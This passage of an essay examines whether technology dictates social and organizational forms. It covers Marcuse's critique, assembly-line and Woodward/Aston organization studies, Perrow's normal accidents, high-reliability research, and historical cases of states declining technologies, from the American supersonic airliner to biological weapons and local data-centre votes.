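He also noticed that Marcuse hesitated. In the same chapter that ties science to domination, Marcuse allows that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well, then argues that this neutrality matters less once technology shapes a whole culture.

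Habermas is right if "different facts" means that experiments would come out differently. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine under the same conditions whether the ammonia goes into fertilizer or explosives. Marcuse's phrase makes sense only if it means that scientists would look for other facts. From the 1920s onwards, for example, American plant breeders put much of their effort into hybrid maize. Farmers have to buy its seed every year because the next generation yields less, and this suited the seed companies. If breeders had worked as hard on maize that farmers could save and replant, they would know more about it today, but everything they learned about hybrids would still be true.

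### Feenberg's defence

Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, separates two arguments that Marcuse conflated. The first, which comes from Marx, is that technical progress can benefit everyone only once it is free of the demands of capitalism. The second, which Feenberg places close to Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, is that technical reason suits domination under any system. Habermas's objection mainly damages the second argument.

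Feenberg's defence of Marcuse doesn't need a new science. Engineers build particular machines, such as a loom or a boiler, rather than "control of nature" in general, and the laws of mechanics allow many designs for each. Feenberg has pointed out that old photographs of factories show machines built to the height of the children who worked them. Taller machines would have obeyed the same physics, but mill owners employed children, so engineers designed for them. Until people began to object to child labour, the height of a machine seemed a purely technical matter.

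The machine's design still reflects the engineers' aim after they have gone, even if, as Habermas could say, they were only using the same reasoning for a different aim. An owner who wants to hire adults must rebuild the frames or have them stoop all day, so it's misleading to call the machine a neutral means, equally suited to any purpose.

The defence supports a much weaker claim than Marcuse's. Particular designs may be domination, but this has to be shown case by case, and it no longer follows that technology as such is domination.

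### What the assembly line needed

The assembly line is a good test case because it raised output enormously and workers hated it. Henry Ford gave figures in *My Life and Work* (1922) for the magneto, the part that supplied the engine's spark.

| Change | Labour per magneto |
|---|---|
| One worker does the whole job | about 20 minutes |
| The job is split into 29 operations | 13 minutes 10 seconds |
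| The line is raised by eight inches | 7 minutes |
| The speed of the line is adjusted | 5 minutes |

Raising the line cut the time by nearly half, a bigger proportion than any other change, and it had nothing to do with controlling anyone. A factory that belonged to its workers would have done it too. (Practice probably accounts for some of the gain.)

Splitting the job cut the time by about a third, but it also made workers easier to replace. Ford wrote that 43% of the jobs in his factory took no more than a day to learn. Workers who are easy to replace are in a weak position to argue about the pace. Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote, engineering journalists who studied the plant in 1914, reported that the moving chain hurried the slower men and held back the faster ones. That kept parts from piling up, which is useful in any factory, but it also replaced some of the foreman's supervision.

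Since one feature can serve both purposes, the best evidence comes from plants that changed only part of the assembly line. General Motors closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982, and it reopened two years later as a joint venture with Toyota, with many of the same workers. They still did jobs of about a minute on a moving line, but teams now timed and redesigned those jobs instead of engineers, and any worker could pull a cord to stop the line. The plant was soon making cars with far less labour than before and with fewer defects. It had achieved high output without giving managers sole control over how jobs were timed and when the line stopped.

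Marcuse might have seen the Fremont plant as the best example of his 1941 claim that technological rationality turns outside compulsion into self-discipline. A worker who times herself fits that description better than the workers Taylor timed. The teams could decide how to build a car with less effort, but not how many cars the plant should build.

Volvo went further at Uddevalla, in Sweden, where from 1989 small teams built whole cars that stood still while they worked. By late 1992 the plant needed roughly as many hours per car as Volvo's conventional line in Gothenburg. Fremont needed far fewer hours than either, so a moving line does seem to have been more productive, at least when workers could stop it. Volvo closed Uddevalla in 1993, after the company's sales had fallen. There were ordinary commercial reasons, since Uddevalla had no body or paint shop and Gothenburg had spare capacity.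 The decision was made by the company's board, on which employ 
representatives were a minority.

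## Whether technology dictates the form of organizations

Fremont and Uddevalla show that managers can organize car-making in more than one way, but two plants are too few to establish how much freedom managers usually have. Organization theorists looked for an answer in surveys of dozens of firms. They tested their version of the technological imperative, the claim that technology dictates structure, by looking at features such as how many levels of management a firm has and how many people each manager supervises.

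### Woodward's survey

Joan Woodward originally set out to learn whether firms that followed textbook principles of management did better than firms that ignored them, not to study technology. She worked at the South East Essex Technical College, in a research unit that began in 1953 with partial funding from the Marshall Plan, according to *Introduction*, an essay on her career (Sewell and Phillips, 2010). Ford's plant at Dagenham dominated the local economy, but the area also had many small and medium-sized workshops. *Organization Theory* (van Niekerk, 1979) reports that her team surveyed 91% of the area's manufacturing firms with more than 100 employees.

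About half the firms had applied the textbook principles to some extent, but they were not reliably more successful than the rest. Neither a firm's size nor its industry explained its structure. The team could explain the differences only after grouping the firms by how they made their goods. The sociologist Charles Perrow later described this as a valuable discovery that Woodward had made by accident.

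She used three main classes. Unit producers make single items or small batches to order, such as prototypes of electronic equipment. Mass producers make large batches of standard goods, often on an assembly line. Process producers, such as oil refineries, produce in a continuous flow.

| | Unit | Mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of management (median) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| People reporting to the chief executive (median) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
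| Workers per first-line supervisor (average) | about 23 | about 48 | about 15 |
| Firms with a management committee | 3 of 24 | 10 of 31 | 20 of 25 |

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg, in *The Structuring of Organizations*, explains why the number of workers per supervisor rises and then falls as production becomes more automated. Work in a mass-production plant is simple and repetitive, so one supervisor can watch many people while specialists elsewhere plan what they do. In a highly automated process plant, machines do the repetitive work, and most of the remaining workers are skilled people who look after the equipment in small groups. Machines also replace written rules. The typewriter, for example, made office rules about the size and clarity of clerks' handwriting unnecessary.

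Technology also affected which departments had to talk to one another. A unit producer wins an order, designs the product and then makes it, so its salespeople, designers and production staff deal with one another constantly. A mass producer designs its goods first and sells them from stock. In two of Woodward's mass-production firms, middle managers in sales did not know the names of their counterparts in production, although they ate in the same canteen.

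### Firms that did not fit

Woodward also found that successful firms tended to have structures close to the median for their class. A successful unit producer, for example, would probably have three levels of management, rather than two or four. A firm could have a different structure, but it was likely to do worse.

Orlikowski (2010), in *Technology and organization*, counts this finding against technological determinism because it undermined the belief in one best way to organize. This is only half right, because although Woodward rejected a single best structure for all firms, her results suggest one for each class, which leaves managers little freedom once they have decided what to make. That decision is still theirs, and it limits how they can produce, since a firm that wants to build novel prototypes can't mass-produce them. Scott, Dornbusch and colleagues, in *Task Conceptions and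 Work Arrangements*, point out that Woodward herself rejected determinism, and that most researchers in this tradition assumed instead that managers would look for the most efficient arrangement.

But UNC's *SOCI110 Module 6*, a set of university course notes, reports from Woodward's interviews that managers typically didn't know why their firm had a certain span of control, or even that it was unusual. If they weren't deliberately fitting the structure to the technology, they may have arrived at it by trial and error, or competition may have removed the firms whose structure didn't fit. Such competition resembles Dafoe's selection among states, and it should work faster on firms because they fail much more often than states disappear.

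Woodward's survey can't confirm that this happened. If struggling firms copy successful ones, the structure of the successful firms will become typical whether or not the technology requires it. Her assessment of success also included the quality of a firm's management, which an observer might judge partly by how well organized the firm looked. A better test would have followed the ill-fitting firms for ten years to see whether they reorganized, closed or carried on as before.

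Two American studies supported her main results. Edward Harvey (1968) examined 43 industrial organizations and found that those with more specialized, less varied production had more levels of management and a higher proportion of managers. William Zwerman (1970) repeated her study on 55 firms around Minneapolis and confirmed most of her findings, though not the pattern for first-line supervisors. He also found that owner-run firms tended to have fewer levels of management than those run by hired managers, so technology was not the only influence.

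### The Aston group's test

Researchers in Birmingham, at what became the University of Aston, thought Woodward had defined her concepts too loosely. In *Operations Technology and Organization Structure* (1969), David Hickson, Derek Pugh and Diana Pheysey tested her claim on 52 organizations with more than 250 employees each, including vehicle makers, shops and a public water department.

The group measured technology on several scales, including how automated the equipment was, how rigidly one operation followed another and how precisely people could evaluate the work. They combined these scales into a score for "workflow integration". Their most important measure of structure was the "structuring of activities", the extent to which specialized jobs, standard procedures and paperwork governed what employees did.

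In the group's figures, the structuring of activities correlated at 0.69 with an organization's size and only 0.34 with workflow integration. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, about 48% for size and 12% for technology. Size also mattered far more than technology among the 31 manufacturers alone. How far an organization concentrated authority at the top depended mainly on whether it relied on other organizations, such as a parent company. Hickson, Pugh and Pheysey concluded that their evidence did not support the "sweeping" version of the technological imperative.

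They did find that technology affected jobs close to the workflow, such as the proportion of employees who inspected goods or supervised production. This suggested a way to reconcile their results with Woodward's, since her sample included firms with as few as 100 employees. If a foundry with 100 workers automates its casting, the owner, who walks through the workshop every day, may have to reorganize the whole firm. When a company with 5,000 employees automates one foundry, its foremen's jobs will also change, but the work of its lawyers and accountants will stay almost the same.

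Hickson and his colleagues thought of this explanation after seeing their results, so it needed a separate test. John Child and Roger Mansfield (1972) tested it on 83 British business organizations, which averaged 1,542 employees, compared with 3,370 in the Aston sample. Size was again much more closely related to structure than technology was, but they found some support for the idea that technology matters more in small organizations. Among the manufacturers, technology was also moderately related to the number of people reporting to the chief executive, as Woodward had found.

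### What the correlations leave open

Howard Aldrich objected in 1972 that a correlation between size and structure doesn't make size the cause. A company usually chooses its technology first and then hires the people it needs, so technology might determine size as well as structure. The Aston researchers replied that they had measured everything at about the same time, and that no analysis of such data could establish what caused what. They did have later data on 14 organizations, collected after four or five years, which suggested that organizations added rules and specialists as they grew but did not drop them when they shrank. If so, an organization's structure may reflect its largest past size better than its present technology.

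Some of Woodward's results also present a statistical problem because they don't follow a straight line. If unit, mass and process production count as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between these numbers and the averages of 23, 48 and 15 workers per supervisor is only −0.23, even though the class determines the average exactly. Hickson and his colleagues checked for curved relationships, so this doesn't explain away their result. But Peter Blau and his colleagues (1976) rejected several of Woodward's claims when they treated her classes as a single scale. When they compared the three classes separately, they found what they called an impressively consistent pattern, whatever the size of the firm.

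Mintzberg concluded that both sides were partly right. Size better predicts how formal an organization is and how far it centralizes decisions, while technology better predicts the organization's shape, such as its levels of management and spans of control.

Even together, technology and size leave much about an organization's form unexplained. Marc Maurice, Arndt Sorge and Malcolm Warner (1980) compared French, West German and British factories matched for size and production technology. The French factories had taller hierarchies and more supervisors, while the German ones relied more on skilled workers. The researchers traced these differences largely to how each country trained its workers and managers. The differences are evidence that neither technology nor size dictates an organization's form, but they don't prove that individual managers had much choice, since no factory manager could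 replace the national system of apprenticeships.

### Child's strategic choice

Managers have no more freedom if the main influence on structure is size rather than technology. If a company with 2,000 employees must have a certain number of rules and specialists, its size determines its structure as firmly as its machines would have.

John Child argued in 1972 that explaining a firm's structure by its technology or size left out the people who make the decisions. In his view, the people who hold power in an organization, whom he called the "dominant coalition", decide on its structure through a political process. They can also influence its surroundings, for example by moving to a market with fewer competitors, and choose what level of performance to accept.

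How much freedom directors have to choose a company's structure depends on competition. Suppose a company with a well-fitting structure can make a pump for £95, and one with a poorly fitting structure for £100. If competition holds the price at £97, the second company loses £3 on every pump and must reorganize or close. If a patent lets it charge £110, it makes £10 a pump instead of the £15 it could have made. Its directors can then keep the structure they prefer, perhaps because it protects their own positions, as long as the owners accept the lower profit.

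Child's argument therefore limits Woodward's finding without contradicting it. Firms whose structure doesn't fit their technology may well do worse, but they don't always fail. The freedom Child describes also belongs mainly to directors. Van Niekerk observes that Child says much less about the employees who have to respond to the coalition's decisions. Giving the board more options may not give an assembly worker any more say.

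### Perrow's four kinds of work

Woodward's classes apply only to manufacturing. Perrow's *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (1967) proposed a scheme that could also apply to a school or a prison. It classifies work by how often people meet a case that the usual procedure doesn't cover, and by whether they can analyse such a case step by step or must rely on experience and intuition.

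| | Few exceptions | Many exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Analysable** | Routine, e.g. making screws | Engineering, e.g. building heavy machines to order |
| **Hard to analyse** | Craft, e.g. making fine glassware | Non-routine, e.g. aerospace research |

Perrow expected routine work to suit a centralized organization with many rules, because managers can settle nearly everything in advance. Non-routine work needs people who can use their own judgment and consult one another. In craft work, supervisors who know the material should have more discretion than technical planners, while in engineering the technical staff should have more. Decades later, in *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations*, Perrow (2010) summed up Woodward's result in similar terms, though he said he was putting it crudely.

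The scheme leaves open who decides whether the work is routine. Perrow and his colleagues had studied institutions for delinquent children, where the same children could make for routine or non-routine work depending on what the staff believed. Staff who thought that all the children needed obedience and drill would treat the work as routine, but it would be non-routine for staff who thought they must try to understand each child's different problem.

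Scott and colleagues developed this into an objection to the whole line of research. They observed that teachers tend to notice the differences between pupils, while administrators notice what the pupils have in common. Each group's view supports an arrangement that gives it more control. When the two groups disagree, Scott and his colleagues expected the more powerful group's view to determine how the work is organized. The structure may then fit the technology only because the same people have defined both. This objection is serious for schools and hospitals but matters less for a refinery, where the temperatures at which crude oil boils don't depend on what managers believe.

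### Technologies that need two structures at once

Perrow's later work on accidents dealt with technologies that leave managers much less choice about how to organize. He began it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 and published it as *Normal Accidents* in 1984.

Perrow's theory has two main concepts, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a critical paper on the debate that followed, defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected ways. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a short notice of the book, explains that a process is tightly coupled if it must finish within a certain time once it has begun. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetable error can wait a few days to be fixed. In a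 system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the result a "normal" accident because it follows from how the system is built, even if such accidents are rare.

At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. From their instruments, the reactor then appeared to have too much water, but it was losing water through the valve. They had been trained never to let one of the tanks fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

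Perrow thought that tight coupling requires central control, because operators have no time for discussion and must carry out prescribed steps without question. Complexity requires decentralized control, because nobody can write instructions for an unforeseen combination of failures. The people nearest the trouble have to be free to investigate and try things. The operators at Three Mile Island followed a rule that was sensible in ordinary conditions but made the accident worse. But if every operator were free to improvise, some would damage a reactor that the standard procedure would have saved.

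| | Few unexpected interactions | Many unexpected interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, railways: central control | Nuclear power stations, space missions: both central control and local discretion |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, post offices: either will do | Universities, research firms: local discretion |

The examples come from the chart in Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, *Accidents, Normal*. He places most manufacturing among the loosely coupled systems with few unexpected interactions, where either kind of control works. This fits Child's argument better than the idea that technology dictates a factory's structure. A nuclear power station, at the other extreme, does have strict requirements for the people who run it, but no organization can fully meet them.

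Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some other technologies, such as shipping and genetic engineering, and keep improving more tolerable ones, such as aircraft and chemical plants. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he recalls his reasoning more tentatively, writing that if a system of this kind could also cause a catastrophe, "perhaps it should not exist". Perrow judged technologies by what organizational structures people could actually run, whereas organization theorists had taken the technology as given and asked what structure it needed.

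Engineers can also change the technology to make it easier to run. Some newer reactors, such as Westinghouse's AP1000, can cool themselves without electric power or operator action for three days after a shutdown. This loosens the coupling by giving people time to find out what has gone wrong.

### Organizations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that ran dangerous technologies with very few accidents. These included American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Other researchers joined them, and their work became known as the study of high-reliability organizations.

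Researchers who studied high reliability organizations replied to Perrow that an organization can combine central control with local discretion by switching between them. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command. But when many aircraft are landing, authority passes to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a summary of the research, lists other practices the researchers thought important, including duplicate channels of communication, constant training, learning from near misses and leaders who put safety first.

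Training and a shared culture are meant to resolve Perrow's dilemma. If everyone has learned the same priorities, leaders can trust the people on the spot to make the same decisions the leaders would. Perrow had described this kind of control in 1973, when he wrote that managers can leave decisions to subordinates and still predict the results by controlling the information and rewards on which subordinates base them. It works in situations that resemble the ones people have trained for, but Perrow was worried about situations that don't.

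The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the high-reliability theory to do better, since there had never been an accidental nuclear war, but he found many near misses that supported Perrow. In one, on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the signal for interceptors armed with nuclear missiles to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

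An alarm meant to make the bases safer had interacted with bad wiring in a way nobody had foreseen, as Perrow's theory would predict. But an officer on the spot also corrected the mistake without waiting for instructions from headquarters, the kind of behaviour the Berkeley researchers admired.

The episode also shows that backups are less reliable when a single fault can disable all of them. Suppose each of two alarms fails once in every 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 emergencies. If a wiring fault also disables both once in 1,000 emergencies, both will fail about once in 900, or roughly eleven times as often. A third alarm on the same wiring would hardly help.

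The safety record of commercial flying is good evidence for the high-reliability researchers. Perrow classed aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, but by the statistician Arnold Barnett's estimates, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Perrow never wanted to abandon flying, and by "normal" he didn't mean frequent, so his theory can't settle by itself which technologies to give up. Suppose the world runs 400 reactors for 25 years, or 10,000 reactor-years. If a serious accident happens once in 10,000 reactor-years on average, the chance of at least one is about 63%. If it happens once in 100,000, the chance is about 10%. Such an accident is inevitable in the long run at either rate, so people have to decide how much risk they will accept in return for the electricity.

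The high-reliability researchers didn't claim that every organization could copy an aircraft carrier. A navy can afford spare crews and constant practice because it doesn't have to sell anything. A power company that spent as much on them would have higher costs than a competitor that trained its operators less and was lucky enough to avoid an accident for twenty years. Woodward's successful firms had the structures that were profitable in their markets. Where accidents are rare, those may not be the safest structures unless a regulator holds every competitor to the same standard.

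## Technologies that rivals chose not to build or keep

Ellul held that anyone who faces a technically equipped rival must adopt the rival's methods or lose. As a universal rule, this is false if even one state came to no harm after refusing a useful technique that its rival had. Such cases exist, but many popular examples are poor because there was no serious rival or the technique was not much use.

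### What a fair test needs

A refusal counts as evidence against Ellul only if it meets three conditions. At least one rival must have been able to build the technology. The people who refused must have expected an advantage from it, since rejecting a useless technology takes no restraint. They must also have kept to their decision long enough to suffer any consequences.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower test. It collects case studies in which someone could have expected to gain a good deal from a technology but declined it because of harm to others. This is a sensible way to find out whether ethical concerns can outweigh self-interest. Ellul's claim is broader, so a government that gives up a useful weapon only to save money also counts against it.

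*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists many candidates, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and an early Soviet computer network. Maas says his wider survey includes about 160, many of which need further investigation. Some would probably fail the test. The essay attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but petrol cars could also travel further and refuel in minutes, so drivers who bought them were not resisting a technological advantage.

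Rivals that have long gone without a technology may also have lost the ability to build it, rather than still be choosing not to. In *Technically Lost*, Maas notes that know-how can fade little more than a decade after production stops. When American engineers returned to the F-1 engine of the Saturn V moon rocket in 2013, they had to redesign almost all of it, even though the original drawings were still on file.

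### The American supersonic airliner

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in November 1962. The following June, President Kennedy announced plans for an American supersonic airliner, a day after Pan American took options on Concorde. Rivalry therefore started the American programme, as Ellul would have expected. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs and chose Boeing's design at the end of 1966.

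Supporters of the American supersonic airliner hoped to sell about 500 aircraft by 1990 at roughly $40 million each. They warned that airlines would otherwise buy Concorde. Senator William Proxmire asked why taxpayers should finance an aircraft that private investors wouldn't. The physicist William Shurcliff campaigned against the sonic boom, which people would hear along the whole route, and other scientists warned that the exhaust might damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to stop the funding, and the Senate agreed, 51 to 46.

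This case meets the conditions well because Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 had both flown, many people expected a large market, and no American manufacturer has put a supersonic airliner into service since.

When the United States abandoned its supersonic airliner, thousands of Boeing workers lost their jobs in Seattle, where the company had already made deep cuts, and the federal government wrote off about $1 billion. Britain and France lost more by continuing with Concorde. They spent over £1 billion on development and recovered very little of it. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the two countries' own airlines. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months.

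The United States also reduced what its rivals could gain from supersonic airliners by banning civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. The ban and rising fuel prices both contributed to Concorde's failure. A country with a large enough market can decline to build a technology and also make it less valuable to everyone else.

A defender of Ellul could say that Congress simply recognized a bad aircraft sooner than the Europeans did. That is easier to say now than in 1971, when six House members could have reversed the result by changing their votes.

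### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, which had begun during the Second World War. The weapons had worked in tests in the mid-1960s, when the armed forces released live bacteria upwind of caged monkeys on barges in the Pacific and infected many of them.

The biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the effectiveness of germ weapons was a reason to stop developing them. They were cheap, so by developing them the United States would show smaller countries how to kill on a scale otherwise possible only for nuclear powers. Nixon also had another deterrent. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

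The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned developing or possessing biological weapons but had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly enlarged its own programme behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites the Soviet programme as the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider unethical. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later emigrated, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too.

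American restraint therefore failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but it lasted. The fact that it lasted is weaker evidence than it first appears, because for years American officials did not know how large the Soviet programme was. But they publicly raised their suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 and still did not resume their own programme. They learned much more about the Soviet programme from a defector in 1989.

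Abstaining exposed the public to a risk whose size it did not know. If the Soviet Union had used its biological weapons, the United States could not have replied in kind, though it had thousands of nuclear warheads. The attack never came, and the people the Soviet programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens, most of them in Sverdlovsk. The same decision could have been far more dangerous for a country without nuclear weapons.

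### Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades warlords had thousands. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then turned away from guns, which Europeans thought impossible. After the Tokugawa family took control in the early seventeenth century, the government restricted gunsmiths, production fell and warriors went back to the sword. Perrin thought the samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman, and valued swords as symbols of rank and as works of art. Athenarium's *Bandwagon jumping* repeats the familiar version, in which guns survived only for hunting until American warships arrived.

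Historians of Japan have objected to much of this. The Tokugawa controlled guns but never banned them, although Verfassungsblog's essay lists a 250-year "firearms ban". Lords kept gunners in their armies, and the government used firearms against the Shimabara rebels in 1637–38. David Howell describes villagers keeping large numbers of guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. The end of the wars is the simplest explanation for the fall in production, since armies would have bought fewer guns in peacetime even if nobody had rejected them.

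Japan's experience is a poor test of whether people can refuse a technique that their rivals use, because the Tokugawa had defeated their rivals at home and no foreign power seriously threatened to invade. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in 1853, the government began to buy and cast modern guns almost at once.

Japan's neglect of weapons harmed people who lived two centuries after the decision. Under treaties signed in 1858, Japan had to accept low tariffs and let foreign consuls try their own citizens. It did not fully regain control of its tariffs until 1911. More matchlocks wouldn't have helped against steamships with shell-firing guns. Japan lacked the long series of improvements that European states had made while fighting one another, but its people had also been spared those wars.

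Japan was a premodern society, but Maas argues in *No True Scotland* against dismissing societies for that reason. He considers several criteria for which societies count as properly technological, such as their monuments, art, treatment of their people, longevity and contribution to the industrial revolution, and none of them gives a clear line. If only societies that developed certain technologies count, then by definition all such societies converge on them. Historians also disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so they can't say which earlier techniques led towards it.

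To Robert Heilbroner, technical change before capitalism looked more like a matter of chance, because no "economic force field" guided it. Maas disagrees, arguing that premodern societies were not static and that their slower pace of change can make it easier to see the effects of a single invention.

Maas is right that a case's age is no reason to exclude it. The strength of the rivalry matters much more, and some premodern rivalries were intense. The Mamluk horsemen who ruled Egypt despised handguns and left them mostly to troops of lower status. The Ottomans, who had many more guns, conquered the Mamluks in 1516 and 1517, though the defection of a Mamluk governor also helped. Anyone who cites Japan as evidence that states can choose whether to keep a technology must also cite the Mamluks as evidence that rivalry can force that choice.

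### Multiple-warhead missiles

In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. The journalist Deborah Shapley describes their history in the *Daedalus* issue of Baker and colleagues. The early work was meant to overcome a future Soviet missile defence. By 1972, when the two countries signed their first agreement on strategic arms, the new warheads had become an American advantage that could help persuade the Senate to approve the agreement. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, decided not to seek a ban on them in the agreement.

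The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1975. Its missiles were larger than the American ones, which had been a disadvantage but now meant they could carry more warheads. American officials thought the largest could hold as many as forty, compared with three on the main American missile. They began to fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles, and President Carter proposed moving new missiles between shelters, at a cost of $40 billion. Shapley thought American restraint could have stopped or delayed these developments.

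Multiple warheads also make striking first more tempting. Suppose an attacker has to aim two warheads at each enemy missile to be confident of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses up 200 missiles to destroy 100, but with ten per missile it needs only 20.

The two governments had discussed a ban in 1970, but each proposed terms that protected its own position. The Americans asked for inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production but not testing, which would have let it catch up. Both countries could observe flight tests from a distance, so a ban on testing might have worked without inspectors.

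If the United States had abstained, it would have given up a lead that turned out to last about five years. The armed forces would have lost a weapon they wanted, and Nixon might have lost votes in the Senate. Taxpayers in both countries paid for the decision to go ahead, and everyone within range of the missiles was in greater danger. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

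### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of data centres won a series of local votes in the United States on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that opponents won 40 of them. The results included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, but nine of the 40 votes were only advisory. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain developments.

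Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. An organizer in Florida told him that people on the doorstep almost always brought up data centres and utility bills. Others objected to pollution or water use. These voters rejected a building near their homes, and many probably use the services such buildings provide.

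A town that refuses a project gives up tax revenue and construction work, and may not escape the harm. Suppose a data centre raises electricity bills by $5 a month across a grid that serves 100 towns. If one town refuses it and a neighbour accepts, households in the first town avoid the noise but still pay the $5, and the neighbour gets the taxes.

Local refusals reduce the national number of data centres only if developers cannot build elsewhere. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio had 21 of the measures but already has more than 200 working data centres. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. For the next three months, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center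 boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Both counts include delayed projects, and companies may build the blocked ones elsewhere.

Data center construction has continued despite the opposition. A chart in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) shows 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 a year earlier, yet Davis and Olson write that the buildout "surges on". Developers are also short of skilled workers and equipment, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). If the supply of electrical transformers limits total construction, a town that rejects a project may only free its transformers for another site.

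The effect could be larger from 2028. Just before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimated that about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the top 20 states in 2027 was already under construction. They forecast 62.2 gigawatts for the whole country in 2028, most of it not yet under construction, and considered a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to that forecast. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports an estimate that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk after the election, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is about three times the forecast for 2028, so developers could lose many of these plans and still build a great deal. But a state can close far more sites at once than a town can, and the national total would probably fall if several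 large states did so.

### Do people refuse only what they can do without?

Lists of refusals have a selection problem, because they may include only technologies that offered a slight advantage. Suppose rivals consider 100 technologies, of which 90 would give a slight advantage and 10 a decisive one. If they refuse a third of the slight ones and none of the decisive ones, a historian will find 30 refusals, which show that rivals can refuse a technology even though they never refused a decisive one. Even Maas's 160 candidates can't settle whether rivals refuse decisive technologies without a count of the technologies that rivals adopted and an estimate of how much advantage each gave.

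In the arms agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences, which Shapley says looked impractical that year, but did not limit multiple warheads, a technology that worked.

A technology can also be very valuable without giving anyone an advantage over a rival. AI Impacts estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available over a month sooner. That could have prevented thousands of deaths and produced economic gains of billions or even trillions of dollars. But it isn't clear that a vaccine company could have captured much of that value. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who stood to gain the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

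Maas sees a bias in the opposite direction. People underestimate how often states show restraint because the weapons states built are much better known than the ones they declined. People may also assume that a state which declined a weapon must have found it unworkable, which rules out any counterexample in advance. Judging a technology's advantage by what people believed at the time avoids this problem. By that standard, the supersonic airliner and biological weapons were both real refusals, since many officials expected the airliner to sell and the biological weapons had worked in tests.

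Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence that states sometimes refuse a decisive advantage. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear programmes that states pursued or considered, and most of them ended without a bomb. Sweden had the reactors and the engineers, belonged to no alliance and lay close to the Soviet Union. It still gave up its plans in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union never attacked. Sweden gave them up partly because a bomb would have taken money from its other forces and partly because many Swedes opposed it.

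But Swedish leaders also expected that the United States would probably help them in a war, and a few Swedish bombs would not have matched the Soviet arsenal. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up nuclear weapons while the other had them. Maas himself thinks restraint is easier when a technology takes a long time to develop, has an uncertain payoff and earns nothing during development. He thinks AI has these features to a lesser degree or not at all.

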